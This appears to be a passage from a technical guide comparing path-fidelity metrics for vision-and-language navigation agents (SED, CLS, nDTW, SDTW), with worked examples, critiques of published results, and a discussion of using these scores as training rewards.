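Indirect test routes help only if the score also uses the points between the start and the goal. Success weighted by edit distance (SED), which Chen and colleagues introduced with Touchdown, does this by comparing sequences of moves, not counting turns on the spot. An average Touchdown route runs through 35 street panoramas.

### Counting the moves that match

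The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The formula is:

SED = the average over all episodes of S × (1 − ED / M)

Success weighted by edit distance (SED) for a single run is S(1 − ED/M), where S is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise, ED is the edit distance between the agent's sequence and the reference sequence, and M is the length of the longer sequence. A successful agent whose sequence matches the reference exactly scores 1.

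Papers differ on what goes into the sequences. Chen and colleagues list the panoramas the agent visited, while Jain and colleagues and Ilharco and colleagues list its moves, each a pair of consecutive positions. The choice changes the scores in the example hall.

| Agent | SED over moves | SED over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Early-stopping agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact follower | 1.00 | 1.00 |
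| Recovering agent | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The shortcut agent's single move, from the start to the bench, is not one of the three reference moves, so it scores 0 on the first version. It gets half credit on the second because it visits two of the four reference positions. Every agent begins at the reference start, so the second version always gives a successful agent some credit. The early-stopping agent scores 0 on both versions because it failed.

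SED also penalises small differences heavily. Suppose an agent walks (0,0), (1,6), (5,6), (6,0), passing one metre to the side of the clock and one metre short of the statue. Most people would say it had followed the instruction, but it shares no move with the reference path, so its SED over moves is 0, the same as the shortcut agent's. Jain and colleagues give an example on a navigation graph where one path stays close to the reference and another strays much further, yet both have an SED of 0. In continuous space, this problem would affect nearly every episode, because two paths almost never pass through identical points.

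It matters less on Touchdown's streets, where there are few ways to walk alongside a route without being on it. Chen and colleagues' best model completed 10.7% of test routes and had an SED of 0.104. Dividing the SED by the completion rate gives an average agreement of about 97% between its successful paths and the reference, so SED added little to the completion rate. Agents that reached the goal had nearly always followed the route, which fits the team's view that an agent is unlikely to find the goal by searching a graph of 29,641 panoramas.

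*TrajPrism* (2026), a benchmark built on city routes recorded as GPS coordinates, uses edit distance on real sequences, a more lenient measure related to SED and taken from earlier work. It counts two points as matching if they lie within a set distance of each other. With a tolerance of more than a metre, the agent that walked just beside the clock and the statue would match the reference completely. The penalty for each point is still all or nothing, depending on whether the point is within the tolerance.

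### SED scores that the formula does not allow

The bracketed term in the SED formula is never more than 1, so an episode's SED cannot exceed its success score, and average SED cannot exceed the success rate. Two published tables nevertheless list an average SED higher than the success rate.

Ilharco and colleagues averaged a million random walks on R2R and reported an SED of 5.8% and a success rate of 5.1%. On R4R, SED was 16.5% and the success rate was 13.7%. Chance cannot explain these results, because SED cannot exceed the success score in any episode. Most likely, the team's code computed something other than the printed formula. *Retouchdown* has a smaller discrepancy on its test set, with an SED of 13.1% and a completion rate of 12.8%, but its development-set figures are consistent.

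The error affects Ilharco and colleagues' criticism that SED scores random paths above those of trained agents. Their evidence is the R4R result, where the reported scores were 13.7% for random walks and 9.6% and 9.4% for two trained agents. Under the printed formula, the random walks could reach 13.7% only if every successful one had matched its reference path move for move. Their true score must be far lower, and it may well be below the trained agents' scores. The objection about paths that run close beside the reference doesn't depend on these numbers and still holds.

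### Five requirements for a fidelity measure

Before proposing a replacement, Jain and colleagues set out five properties that a measure of path fidelity should have:

1. Path similarity. The score should depend on every point of both paths, and leaving the reference path should lower it even if the agent reaches the same goal.
2. Soft penalties. Large departures should cost more than small ones, so a path that never touches the reference but stays near it should still score fairly well.
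3. Unique optimum. Only an exact match with the reference path should get a perfect score.
4. Scale invariance. Scores should be consistent across datasets.
5. Computational tractability. A computer should be able to calculate the score quickly.

SPL lacks the first property because it uses only the end of the reference path, and it lacks the third because two different paths can tie for shortest. The team says SED lacks only the second. The third property is the most debatable requirement because it treats the recorded route as the only correct way to follow the instruction.

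### Building the coverage score

Coverage weighted by length score (CLS), the measure Jain and colleagues proposed, combines how near the agent came to each reference point with how far it walked.

Path coverage (PC) starts from the reference points. For each one, find the nearest point on the agent path and call the distance between them d. Then:

PC = the average over all reference points of exp(−d / t)

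Here t is the success threshold, which is 3 metres indoors. A reference point contributes 1 if the agent visited it, 0.72 if the agent missed it by 1 metre, 0.37 if by 3 metres and 0.14 if by 6 metres. Distances are walking distances, as in the other measures.

Coverage alone would be easy to inflate, because an agent that wandered through the whole building would pass every reference point. The second part of CLS guards against this by comparing the distance the agent walked with an expected length:

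expected length = PC × length of the reference path

An agent that covered half the route should, on this reasoning, have walked about half its length. The length score (LS) measures the departure from that expectation, and CLS is the product of the two parts:

LS = expected length / (expected length + |expected length − length of the agent path|)

CLS = PC × LS

CLS has a similar structure to SPL, but coverage replaces the yes-or-no success term and the expected length replaces the shortest distance to the goal. Wide search still lowers the score sharply. A system that recorded 1,257 metres of walking for a 10-metre route, as the Speaker-Follower system did with beam search, could score no more than 0.01 on CLS.

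The length score can penalize long paths more than short ones. An agent that walks twice the expected length gets 0.5, and the score keeps falling towards 0 as the path grows. A path that is too short never scores below 0.5, which is what an agent gets if it doesn't move.

The formula becomes simpler when the agent path is exactly as long as the reference path. Call that length L. The expected length is PC × L, which is never more than L, so the difference between expected and actual length is L − PC × L. Adding this to the expected length gives L, and therefore:

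LS = (PC × L) / L = PC

CLS = PC × PC = PC²

In this case any loss of coverage counts twice. Suppose one agent walks the full length of a long route about 2.1 metres to one side, while an idealised agent covers half the route perfectly, then stops and gets no credit for the rest. Both have a coverage of about 0.5. The second agent scores 0.5 because it walked the expected length, which is half the route. The first agent's score drops to 0.25 because it walked further than expected. The expected length makes sense for an agent that stopped midway, but not for one that walked to one side, since that takes as many steps as following the route exactly.

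### The four agents scored

The shortcut agent visits the start and the bench, which contribute 1 each. The clock and the statue are each 6 metres from the nearest point on its path and contribute 0.14 each, for an average of 0.57. The expected length is 0.57 × 18, or 10.2 metres. The agent walked 6 metres, 4.2 fewer than expected, so its length score is 10.2 / (10.2 + 4.2), or 0.71. Multiplying this by the average of 0.57 gives 0.40.

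| Agent | Path coverage | Expected length | Distance walked | Length score | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0.57 | 10.2 m | 6 m | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Early-stopping agent | 0.82 | 14.7 m | 14 m | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Exact follower | 1.00 | 18 m | 18 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recovering agent | 1.00 | 18 m | 30 m | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under CLS, the shortcut agent, which had a perfect SPL, comes last, and the exact follower's score rises from 0.33 to 1.00. The ranking also reverses on Jain and colleagues' winding route, where the direct path has a CLS of 0.23 (SPL 1.0) and the path that stayed close to the described route has a CLS of 0.87 (SPL 0.17). Of the two graph paths that scored 0 on SED, the nearer one has a CLS of 0.89 and the other 0.48. The agent that passed a metre from the clock and the statue gets 0.82.

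The early-stopping agent gains the most, going from 0 on SPL and SED to 0.78 on CLS. CLS has no success term and treats the goal as one reference point among several. That suits the speaker who wanted to keep the agent off the wet floor, but not the visitor who asked to be taken to a bench, because the agent with the second-highest score stopped 4 metres from it.

The recovering agent passed every reference point, so its coverage is perfect, and it scores 0.60 only because its 12-metre mistake made its path longer. It would have scored the same if it had instead paced up and down beside the windows for 12 metres. Because coverage is an average over the reference points, CLS reflects how many extra metres an agent walked but not where it walked them. A detour into a room with a collapsed floor lowers the score no more than one of equal length along the correct corridor.

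CLS also gives substantial credit to agents that do very little. An agent that stands still at the start of the hall gets 0.17, partly because the starting point is on the reference path and partly because the length score cannot fall below one half. Jain and colleagues report that random walks in new buildings average 29.0% on R2R and 22.3% on R4R. A CLS of 35% on R4R is therefore much less impressive than it would be if random walks scored near zero.

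The score also depends on the spacing of the points. With a point every 2 metres on both paths, the shortcut agent's score falls from 0.40 to 0.35, because the start and the bench make up two points out of ten instead of two out of four. *Memory-Maze* (2024), a benchmark for robots that guide blind people, handles this by dividing the corridors into 50-centimetre squares and mapping both paths onto them. On one university route, with instructions that people had given online, one version of its navigation system succeeded in 20% of attempts and had a CLS of 0.56. Another version succeeded in 30% but had a CLS of 0.49, and a blind person choosing between them might reasonably care about both measures.

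### Average and maximum deviation

Two simpler measures start from the agent's points instead of the reference points. Ilharco and colleagues define average deviation as the mean distance from each point on the agent path to the nearest reference point, and maximum deviation as the largest of those distances. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Agent | Average deviation | Maximum deviation |
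|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0 m | 0 m |
| Early-stopping agent | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Exact follower | 0 m | 0 m |
| Recovering agent | 1 m | 6 m |

Unlike CLS, maximum deviation reflects that the recovering agent went 6 metres away from the route. But the shortcut agent still gets a perfect result, because the start and the bench are both reference points and neither measure accounts for the parts of the route it skipped. Recording its position every 2 metres would raise its maximum deviation only to 2 metres. An agent that never moved would get a perfect result however often its position was recorded.

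*TrajPrism* reports the Hausdorff distance, a related measure of worst-case deviation. It is usually defined as the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other, so skipped landmarks count as well as wrong turns. The shortcut agent's Hausdorff distance is 6 metres because it missed the clock and the statue by that distance. The recovering agent's is also 6 metres, because of its excursion in the wrong direction. These two faults can't be distinguished from a single worst-case figure, although it may be the right measure if one large departure would be dangerous.

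### Covering the route in the wrong order

None of the coverage and deviation measures uses the order in which the agent visited the points. Ilharco and colleagues illustrate this for CLS with a reference path that loops from a to b to c and back to a. An agent that walks the loop in reverse (a, c, b, a) passes the same points and covers the same distance, so its coverage, length score and CLS are all 1.

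Their example is an instruction to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. An agent that follows the route in reverse reaches the bedroom with nothing to leave there, then picks up the newspaper and brings it back to the starting point. CLS is equally unreliable for any errand in which one stop prepares for another, such as fetching a key before going to a locked door or collecting a parcel before delivering it. Ignoring direction does no harm when the task is watering plants or checking that windows are shut, because either direction gets the job done.

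Jain and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They claimed a unique optimum for CLS only if the two paths start at the same point and the reference path is acyclic, meaning it never revisits a place. A later survey, *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021), repeats that CLS meets all five requirements but omits the condition. The omission matters for R4R because some of its joined routes return to where they began.

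Even with the condition, the claim is too strong. The reference path in the hall is acyclic, running from the start to the clock, the statue and then the bench. An agent that goes the other way round, from the start to the bench, the statue and then the clock, visits all four reference points and walks 18 metres, so its CLS is 1.00. But it stops 8.5 metres from the bench, so it fails on success rate, and it has followed every part of the instruction in reverse order. Recording a point every 2 metres reduces its score to 0.81, because it never walks the stretch between the start and the clock. With the same spacing, the early-stopping agent, which did everything in the right order until it stopped, scores 0.79. On a closed loop, the reversed walk scores 1 however closely the points are spaced.

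Wong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, treat insensitivity to order as an advantage. They include "order invariance" among four properties by which they judge navigation measures, because several valid paths often lead to the same goal. That is a good reason not to require a single route, but ignoring order does little to help. An agent that reaches the goal by a different and equally good corridor still loses coverage for every reference point it didn't pass. Ignoring order helps only agents that visit the recorded points in a different sequence.

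CLS is still used, usually alongside measures that account for order. *DV-VLN* (2026) reports it with nDTW and SDTW for RxR's English instructions. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports it for R2R, where it adds less information because every reference path is also the shortest path. Jain and colleagues found that SPL and CLS gave consistent results on R2R. They also used CLS as a training reward.

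On R4R, *3D Gaussian Map with Open-Set Semantic Grouping for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) lists CLS scores in new buildings from 30% for the Speaker-Follower system to 60% for its own agent. The choice of measure changes which of two older agents in the same table, SSM and RelGraph, appears to be the better follower. SSM leads on CLS by 53% to 41%, while RelGraph leads on nDTW by 47% to 39% and succeeds slightly more often. These scores don't establish that SSM visited the right places in the wrong order, because CLS and nDTW differ in more than their treatment of order.

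## Scoring the route in order with dynamic time warping

CLS gives a full score to an agent that walks a loop backwards, because CLS pairs each reference point with the nearest point on the agent's path, regardless of when the agent reached it. Dynamic time warping (DTW) also pairs the points of two paths and adds up the distances between them, but it must pair them in the order they occur along each path.

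Speech researchers used DTW long before anyone applied it to navigation. Two people saying the same word may draw out different parts of it, so comparing the recordings moment by moment finds differences that don't matter. DTW stretches or shrinks parts of one recording (the "warping" in the name) until it lines up with the other as well as possible.

### Pairing the points

A permitted pairing matches the first points of the two paths with each other, and does the same for the last points. From each pair to the next, it moves forward by one point on the reference path, the agent path or both, so a point may belong to several pairs but no point is left out. DTW is the smallest total distance of any permitted pairing.

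The shortcut agent's path has only two points, so its DTW is easy to work out by hand. The two starts are paired, as are the two benches, and the distance within each pair is 0. The clock and the statue must each be paired with either the agent's start or its bench. Pairing both with the start adds 6 + 8.5 = 14.5 metres, as does pairing both with the bench. Pairing the clock with the start and the statue with the bench adds 6 + 6 = 12 metres, the least possible, so DTW is 12.

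Longer paths have too many pairings to list. Two paths of six points each already allow 1,683.

### Filling in the table

A computer finds the least total by solving smaller versions of the problem first. Let C(i, j) be the DTW total for the first i reference points and the first j agent points, and let d(i, j) be the distance between reference point i and agent point j. Then:

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

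The three options are the ways a pairing could have reached this pair: by advancing along the reference path, the agent path, or both. C(0, 0) starts at 0 and every other cell with a zero in its index starts at infinity, which forces the first points of the two paths to form a pair.

This is the completed table for the shortcut agent, with reference points as rows and agent points as columns:

| | Agent at the start | Agent at the bench |
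|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 |
| Clock | 6 | 8.5 |
| Statue | 14.5 | 12 |
| Bench | 20.5 | 12 |

The cell for the statue and the agent at the bench has a distance of 6 metres. The neighbouring totals are 8.5 above, 14.5 to the left and 6 on the diagonal. Adding the smallest of these to the distance gives 6 + 6 = 12. In the last cell, the distance is 0 and the smallest neighbouring total is the 12 above it, so the final total is 12.

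A tutorial by AudioLabs, an audio research group in Erlangen, describes the algorithm as a nested loop that fills in the table, followed by a backtracking step that recovers the best pairing. Here, following the smallest totals back from the last cell leads up to the statue's row, diagonally to the clock and the start, and then up to the first cell, which gives the same pairs found by hand.

The number of cells is the number of reference points times the number of agent points, and each cell takes the same small amount of work. Two 10-metre paths with a point every 0.25 metres need about 1,600 cells, which is trivial for scoring finished episodes. Computing time matters more when nDTW serves as a training reward and has to be updated after every step. Even then, each new agent position adds only one column, and the bottom cell of that column gives the total for the walk so far.

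For very long paths, Ilharco and colleagues suggest FastDTW, an approximate method whose time and memory grow in proportion to path length. FastDTW may miss the best pairing, but it always finds a permitted one, so any error raises the total and makes the agent look slightly worse.

Computing the distances can take more work than filling in the table, because they are walking distances, as in the other measures. For continuous space, Ilharco and colleagues suggest computing the distances between points on a fixed grid beforehand, then looking up the distance between the grid points nearest to each pair of positions.

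### From a total to a score

A raw DTW total is hard to interpret. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (N × t))

N is the number of points on the reference path and t is the success threshold.

Dividing by N adjusts for the length of the route. Every reference point contributes at least one distance, so an agent that stays exactly 1 metre to the side totals about 5 metres on a five-point route and 50 on a fifty-point one, even though it followed both equally well. Dividing by t expresses the result in multiples of the success threshold. The negative exponential then converts a total of 0 to a score of 1 and large totals to scores close to 0.

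nDTW is 0.61 when the DTW distance averages half the threshold per reference point, 0.37 when it averages one threshold, and 0.14 when it averages two. The shortcut agent's 12 metres over four reference points average 3 metres, equal to the threshold, so its nDTW is 0.37.

The threshold in nDTW sets how quickly the score falls as the agent's path departs from any part of the reference route, whereas in success rate it sets only how close to the goal the agent must stop. The shortcut agent would score 0.05 with a threshold of 1 metre and 0.55 with a threshold of 5 metres, so scores that use different thresholds are not comparable, even for identical paths.

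Success weighted by normalised dynamic time warping (SDTW) adds the arrival condition:

SDTW = S × nDTW

S is the same yes-or-no success score as in SPL.

### The measures side by side

The early-stopping agent matches the first three reference points exactly and stops 4 metres from the fourth, so its DTW is 4 and its nDTW is exp(−4/12), or 0.72. The exact follower has a DTW of 0. The recovering agent has a DTW of 6, all from the point 6 metres behind the start, which pairs with the start. Its nDTW is 0.61.

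| Agent | Success | SPL | SED (moves) | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Early-stopping agent | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Exact follower | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recovering agent | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

SPL ranks the shortcut agent first, while CLS and nDTW rank it last. SDTW ranks the exact follower first and the recovering agent second. The early-stopping agent drops from second under nDTW to last under SDTW.

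Both speakers imagined earlier would disagree with the SDTW ranking. The visitor who wants to sit down would rank the shortcut agent higher, and the speaker worried about the wet floor would rank the early-stopping agent above the shortcut agent.

CLS and nDTW rank the four agents in the same order and never differ by more than 0.06, so these paths give little reason to prefer one metric over the other. The agent that passed a metre from the clock and the statue also scores similarly on both, with 0.82 on CLS and 0.85 on nDTW. The metrics differ more when an agent visits places in the wrong order or wanders.

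### Order and detours

Ilharco and colleagues' looping route can be placed in the hall, with a at (0,0), b at (0,6) and c at (6,6). The reference path is a, b, c, a, and the agent walks a, c, b, a. Both paths begin and end at a, so those points add nothing to the DTW distance. Pairing b with c and c with b, each 6 metres apart, gives the smallest total distance, so DTW is 12. nDTW is exp(−12/12), or 0.37, and CLS is 1.

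The hall route in reverse, from the start to the bench, the statue and then the clock, also has a CLS of 1.00. Its nDTW is only 0.24 because DTW pairs the clock with the bench and the bench with the clock. The points in each pair are about 8.5 metres apart, for a total of 17 metres.

nDTW penalises a reversed route, but the size of the penalty depends on how far apart the places are. If the loop's sides were half as long, the reversed walk would score 0.61. Yet the newspaper errand fails completely if done in the wrong order, whatever the size of the home. SDTW doesn't help, because an agent that walks the loop backwards still finishes in the right place.

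nDTW also takes account of where a detour goes, which CLS does not. Suppose both paths have a point every 2 metres. One agent makes the recovering agent's mistake, walking 6 metres the wrong way and back before following the route. Another follows the route but walks back along the windows from the statue to the clock, then forward again. Each has walked 12 extra metres, and CLS gives both 0.60. Their nDTW scores are 0.55 and 0.72, because the second agent was on the described route the whole time.

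Every extra agent position adds a distance to the total, but the divisor grows only with the number of reference points. Long detours therefore lower nDTW, and its value changes if the two paths swap roles. Suppose the instruction was "Turn right and walk to the bench", and the agent went by way of the clock and the statue. DTW is still 12, but the reference path now has only two points, so nDTW is exp(−12/6), or 0.14, instead of 0.37. Passing the two paths to the function in the wrong order will produce believable but incorrect scores.

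As with CLS, a poor agent can score well above zero on nDTW. An agent that never leaves the start of the hall gets 0.18. Ilharco and colleagues' random walks averaged 27.9% on R2R and 18.5% on R4R. Their SDTW averaged only 3.6% and 4.1%, since few of the walks ended near the goal.

Dividing average SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW of the successful episodes. For random walks, this is about 71% on R2R but only 30% on R4R. On R2R, an agent that reaches the goal by chance has usually stayed fairly close to the reference path, because the routes are short and direct.

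### How densely the points lie

A simple case shows that nDTW is not always "insensitive to changes in scale and density of nodes", although Ilharco and colleagues describe it that way. This property would be valuable because a graph agent leaves a point about every 2 metres, while a continuous agent leaves one every 0.25 metres.

Suppose an agent walks exactly along a straight reference path with points at 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres. If the simulator records the agent's position every 2 metres, the points coincide and nDTW is 1. If it records a position every 0.5 metres, the agent path has 13 points. Each of the three gaps between reference points then contains three extra points, which lie 0.5, 1 and 0.5 metres from the nearest reference point and add 2 metres to DTW. DTW is 6, and nDTW is exp(−6/12), or 0.61, even though the agent followed the path exactly.

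| Agent's position recorded every | DTW | nDTW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 m | 1.00 |
| 1 m | 3 m | 0.78 |
| 0.5 m | 6 m | 0.61 |
| 0.25 m | 12 m | 0.37 |

An agent that stood still at the start would have a DTW of 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 and an nDTW of 0.37. At the step size of the continuous benchmarks, an agent that walks the route perfectly scores no higher than one that never moves.

If the reference points are g metres apart, and the agent takes an even number of steps of s metres between them, each gap adds g² / (4s) to DTW. Halving the step doubles the total, so smaller steps can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero. The documentation for curvesimilarities, a software library for comparing curves, has a similar example with two parallel lines 1 unit apart. One line has 10 points and the other has 20, and their DTW is 20. With 10 points on each line, DTW would be 10, even though the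 distance between the lines would be the same.

A mismatch in point spacing can reverse a ranking. Suppose the hall's reference path keeps its four points while the simulator records the agents every metre. The exact follower's nDTW falls from 1.00 to 0.11. The shortcut agent, which ignored the clock and the statue, falls only from 0.37 to 0.24, because its path is shorter and so has fewer extra points. It now scores more than twice as high as the exact follower.

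Turning on the spot can cause the same problem. If the program stores a position after every action, a right-angle turn in steps of 15 degrees adds six copies of the same point. If the agent makes this turn one metre from the nearest reference point, the copies add 6 metres to DTW.

The problem is much smaller in the other direction, because adding reference points increases the divisor as well as the total, while adding agent points increases only the total. With reference points every 0.5 metres and agent points every 2 metres, DTW is again 6, but the reference path now has 13 points, so the divisor is 39 and nDTW is 0.86.

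### Sampling both paths alike

Placing points at the same spacing along both paths before computing the score fixes this. With points every 0.25 metres, each point on a perfect walk can still be up to 0.125 metres from the nearest reference point, so the score stays at about 0.96 or higher.

Equal spacing doesn't make the score completely independent of density. The hall's scores change somewhat when both paths have a point every 2 metres.

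| Agent | nDTW, listed points only | nDTW, a point every 2 m on both paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Early-stopping agent | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Exact follower | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recovering agent | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The ranking stays the same, and the scores converge as the spacing shrinks further, with the shortcut agent's score approaching 0.26. The remaining change is reasonable because the finer version counts the whole walk between landmarks, not just the landmarks. Ilharco and colleagues' claim is roughly right, but only for paths with matching points.

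The code for the continuous benchmarks keeps the reference paths for nDTW in a separate file from the episode data, which allows each path to be stored as the closely spaced positions of a simulated walk instead of a handful of viewpoints. The settings that Chen, An and colleagues published with *Constraint-Aware Zero-Shot Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2024) load the instructions and reference paths from separate files. They set the threshold to 3 metres and the forward step to 0.25 metres, and use the fast approximate form of DTW by default. The settings for *WS-MGMap*, another R2R-CE system, also use separate files and a 0.25-metre step.

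Published scores suggest that the reference and agent paths have similar spacing in practice. An average RxR route has nine viewpoints about 1.9 metres apart. If the code compared those viewpoints with positions recorded every 0.25 metres, even a perfect follower would score only about 0.36. *P3Nav* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that predicts its surroundings before choosing a move, reports an average nDTW of 64.29% on RxR-CE, so the two paths must have had much more similar spacing. Anyone adapting the code to new routes can check the spacing by submitting the reference walk as the agent path, since a score well below 1 means the spacing is wrong.

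In Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition* (2023), entrants ran their own agents and uploaded each path as a list of coordinates. The format required the first coordinate to be the starting position but didn't specify the spacing between coordinates. Google provided starter code that wrote the paths correctly, and entrants who wrote their own code would have needed to match its spacing to get comparable scores.

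Another solution is to convert the agent's continuous path into hops on the navigation graph. The supplement to *Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz et al., 2020) describes a simple algorithm for this, which the team used to compare their agents with graph-based ones. But the graph often represents the open floor poorly, so a smooth walk can turn into a zigzag between viewpoints, and the agent would lose points for turns it never made.

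The divisor is also easy to get wrong, because N is a number of points, not a length in metres. Li and colleagues' formula is correct, with a reference path running from point 1 to point m, but they call m "the reference trajectory length", which a programmer could easily take to mean metres. In the hall, this mistake would replace 4 with 18 and raise the shortcut agent's score from 0.37 to 0.80. The score would then also change if every distance were converted from metres to feet.

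### What SDTW leaves out

Ilharco and colleagues hoped researchers would adopt SDTW as the single summary measure for leaderboards. Its advantages are that it rewards both reaching the goal and following the route, gives random walks scores close to zero, and prevents an agent from scoring well by following most of the route and stopping in the wrong room.

The drawback of SDTW is that, like SPL, it scores every failed episode 0, however closely the agent followed the route. If the early-stopping agent had continued until it was 2.9 metres from the bench, its SDTW would be 0.79. At 3.1 metres, its SDTW would be 0, although its nDTW would still be 0.77. The 20-centimetre difference is less than one forward step in R2R-CE.

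nDTW has the opposite weakness, because the goal is only one reference point among many. On a nine-point route, an agent that follows every other point exactly and stops 4 metres short has an nDTW of 0.86. Someone reading that score alone might not suspect that the agent had failed.

Reporting success rate, nDTW and SDTW together recovers much of what each one hides. SDTW divided by success rate gives the average nDTW of the successful episodes, as in the random-walk example. The failures can be separated out in a similar way:

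average nDTW of failed episodes = (nDTW − SDTW) / (1 − SR)

Li and colleagues list all three measures for eight systems on RxR-CE in new buildings. The last two columns below show the results of the calculation for four of these systems.

| System | SR | nDTW | SDTW | nDTW when successful | nDTW when failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 26.5% | 47.0% | 23.7% | 90% | 32% |
| Reborn | 48.6% | 63.4% | 41.8% | 86% | 42% |
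| ETPNav | 54.8% | 61.9% | 45.3% | 83% | 37% |
| P3Nav | 58.0% | 64.3% | 48.0% | 83% | 39% |

ETPNav beats Reborn on success rate and SDTW, but Reborn has the higher nDTW. Reborn's paths are closer to the reference both when it succeeds and when it fails, while ETPNav reaches the goal more often. SDTW alone doesn't show this difference, and it ranks all eight systems in the same order as success rate does.

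CMA's 90% doesn't necessarily make it the most faithful of the four. It succeeds in only about a quarter of episodes, and those may well be the shorter and easier ones, where staying near the route takes less skill. A fairer comparison of two systems would use only the episodes in which both succeed, which requires per-episode scores.

The failure column is also limited, because an average of 39% could come from episodes that all went moderately wrong or from a mix of near misses and walks in completely the wrong direction. An agent that narrowly misses the goal might only need to get better at judging when to stop, whereas one that sets off the wrong way has probably misread the instruction or its surroundings.

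## Using the score as a training reward

A formula that scores finished walks can also help to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, receives a number called a reward for its moves, and adjusts itself so that moves with better-than-expected results become more likely. The reward can be any number that a program can compute, including success, CLS or nDTW. The choice matters because the agent gets better at whatever the formula measures, even if the researcher intended something else.

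In 2019, Jain and colleagues and Ilharco and colleagues each introduced a measure and tried using it as a training reward. Each team trained one agent with a goal-oriented reward, given for nearing and reaching the goal, and another with a fidelity-oriented reward, which also depended on agreement with the reference path. Jain and colleagues first trained their agents to copy recorded routes move by move, then alternated copying with reward-based training and gradually phased out the copying. Ilharco and colleagues used the same settings with their own code.

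### The four rewards

In the formulas below, d is the walking distance from the agent to the goal, and S and t are the success score and success threshold, as before.

| Reward | After each move | At the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, goal-oriented | d before the move − d after it | S |
| Jain and colleagues, fidelity-oriented | 0 | S + CLS |
| Ilharco and colleagues, goal-oriented | d before the move − d after it | +1 for success, −1 for failure |
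| Ilharco and colleagues, fidelity-oriented | proportional to the gain in nDTW | S × (1 − d / t) |

Jain and colleagues reward their fidelity-oriented agent only when it stops. They also tried rewarding each gain in CLS along the way, but saw no noticeable difference. Ilharco and colleagues reward each move by comparing the path taken so far with the whole reference path.

These are the total rewards for the four agents in the hall, with the nDTW gains counted at face value.

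| Agent | Goal-oriented, Jain | Goal-oriented, Ilharco | Fidelity-oriented, Jain | Fidelity-oriented, Ilharco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agent | 7 | 7 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Early-stopping agent | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Exact follower | 7 | 7 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| Recovering agent | 7 | 7 | 1.60 | 1.43 |

The exact follower ranks first under both fidelity-oriented rewards. The goal-oriented rewards give the same total to every agent that reaches the bench, because the intermediate distances cancel out. The exact follower loses about 2.5 on its way to the clock, which is farther from the bench than the start is, and gains it back by the time it reaches the statue.

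The preference for the shortcut therefore comes from discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight, rather than from this kind of goal-oriented reward itself. Jain and colleagues also used discounting. If each move reduced the value of later rewards by 10%, the shortcut agent would collect 6.9 and the exact follower 5.3. A longer route also gives an agent more chances to get lost before it collects the reward for arriving.

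Under the goal-oriented reward, discounting is also the only thing that discourages wandering. Without it, an agent could walk all around the building before going to the bench and still earn a reward of 7. CLS and nDTW both fall when a path is much too long, so the fidelity-oriented rewards discourage both wandering and leaving the route.

### Training with CLS

Jain and colleagues tested their agents on R4R, whose joined routes are often indirect. They also tested each agent with only the last five tokens (roughly, words) of the instruction and with no instruction. These are the results in new buildings.

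| Agent | Instruction | Distance walked | SR | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | none | 23.6 m | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% |
| Goal-oriented | full | 32.5 m | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Goal-oriented | last five tokens | 29.5 m | 23.4% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Goal-oriented | none | 34.0 m | 19.0% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| Fidelity-oriented | full | 28.5 m | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% |
| Fidelity-oriented | last five tokens | 25.5 m | 18.9% | 5.6% | 25.3% |
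| Fidelity-oriented | none | 22.8 m | 15.5% | 4.9% | 23.0% |

With full instructions, the fidelity-oriented agent scores 14.2 points higher on CLS than the goal-oriented agent, and its success rate is 2.5 points lower. The goal-oriented agent has a lower CLS than random walks, although it succeeds about twice as often.

The goal-oriented agent, however, walked 32.5 metres on average, much farther than the average reference path of 20.2 metres, so it was not taking shortcuts. One might expect this from a reward that hardly discourages wandering. CLS penalises long paths, so distance alone could explain some of the gap in CLS, but probably not much. For a path longer than expected, CLS is inversely proportional to the distance walked, so the goal-oriented agent would have scored only about 23% if it had achieved the same coverage in 28.5 metres.

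Jain and colleagues gave more weight to the results with shortened instructions. When the instructions were cut to their last five tokens, the goal-oriented agent's CLS stayed at 20.4%, while the fidelity-oriented agent's fell by 9.3 points. They concluded that the goal-oriented agent relied little on the instructions and that the fidelity-oriented reward made an agent rely on them more.

The claim about the goal-oriented agent is too strong. With the shortened instruction, its success rate fell by 5.2 points and its SPL by more than half, although CLS did not reflect the decline. The agent had therefore been using the earlier words to find the goal.

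Only part of the fidelity-oriented agent's advantage is due to language. With no instruction, it still led the goal-oriented agent by 5.6 points on CLS, about two fifths of the original gap. It had presumably learned to move in a way that scores well on CLS whatever the instruction says, for example by stopping after a more typical distance. The rest of the gap depends on the words. Results in buildings seen during training support this. The shortened instruction lowered CLS there by 5.3 points for the goal-oriented agent and by 16.0 for the fidelity-oriented agent.

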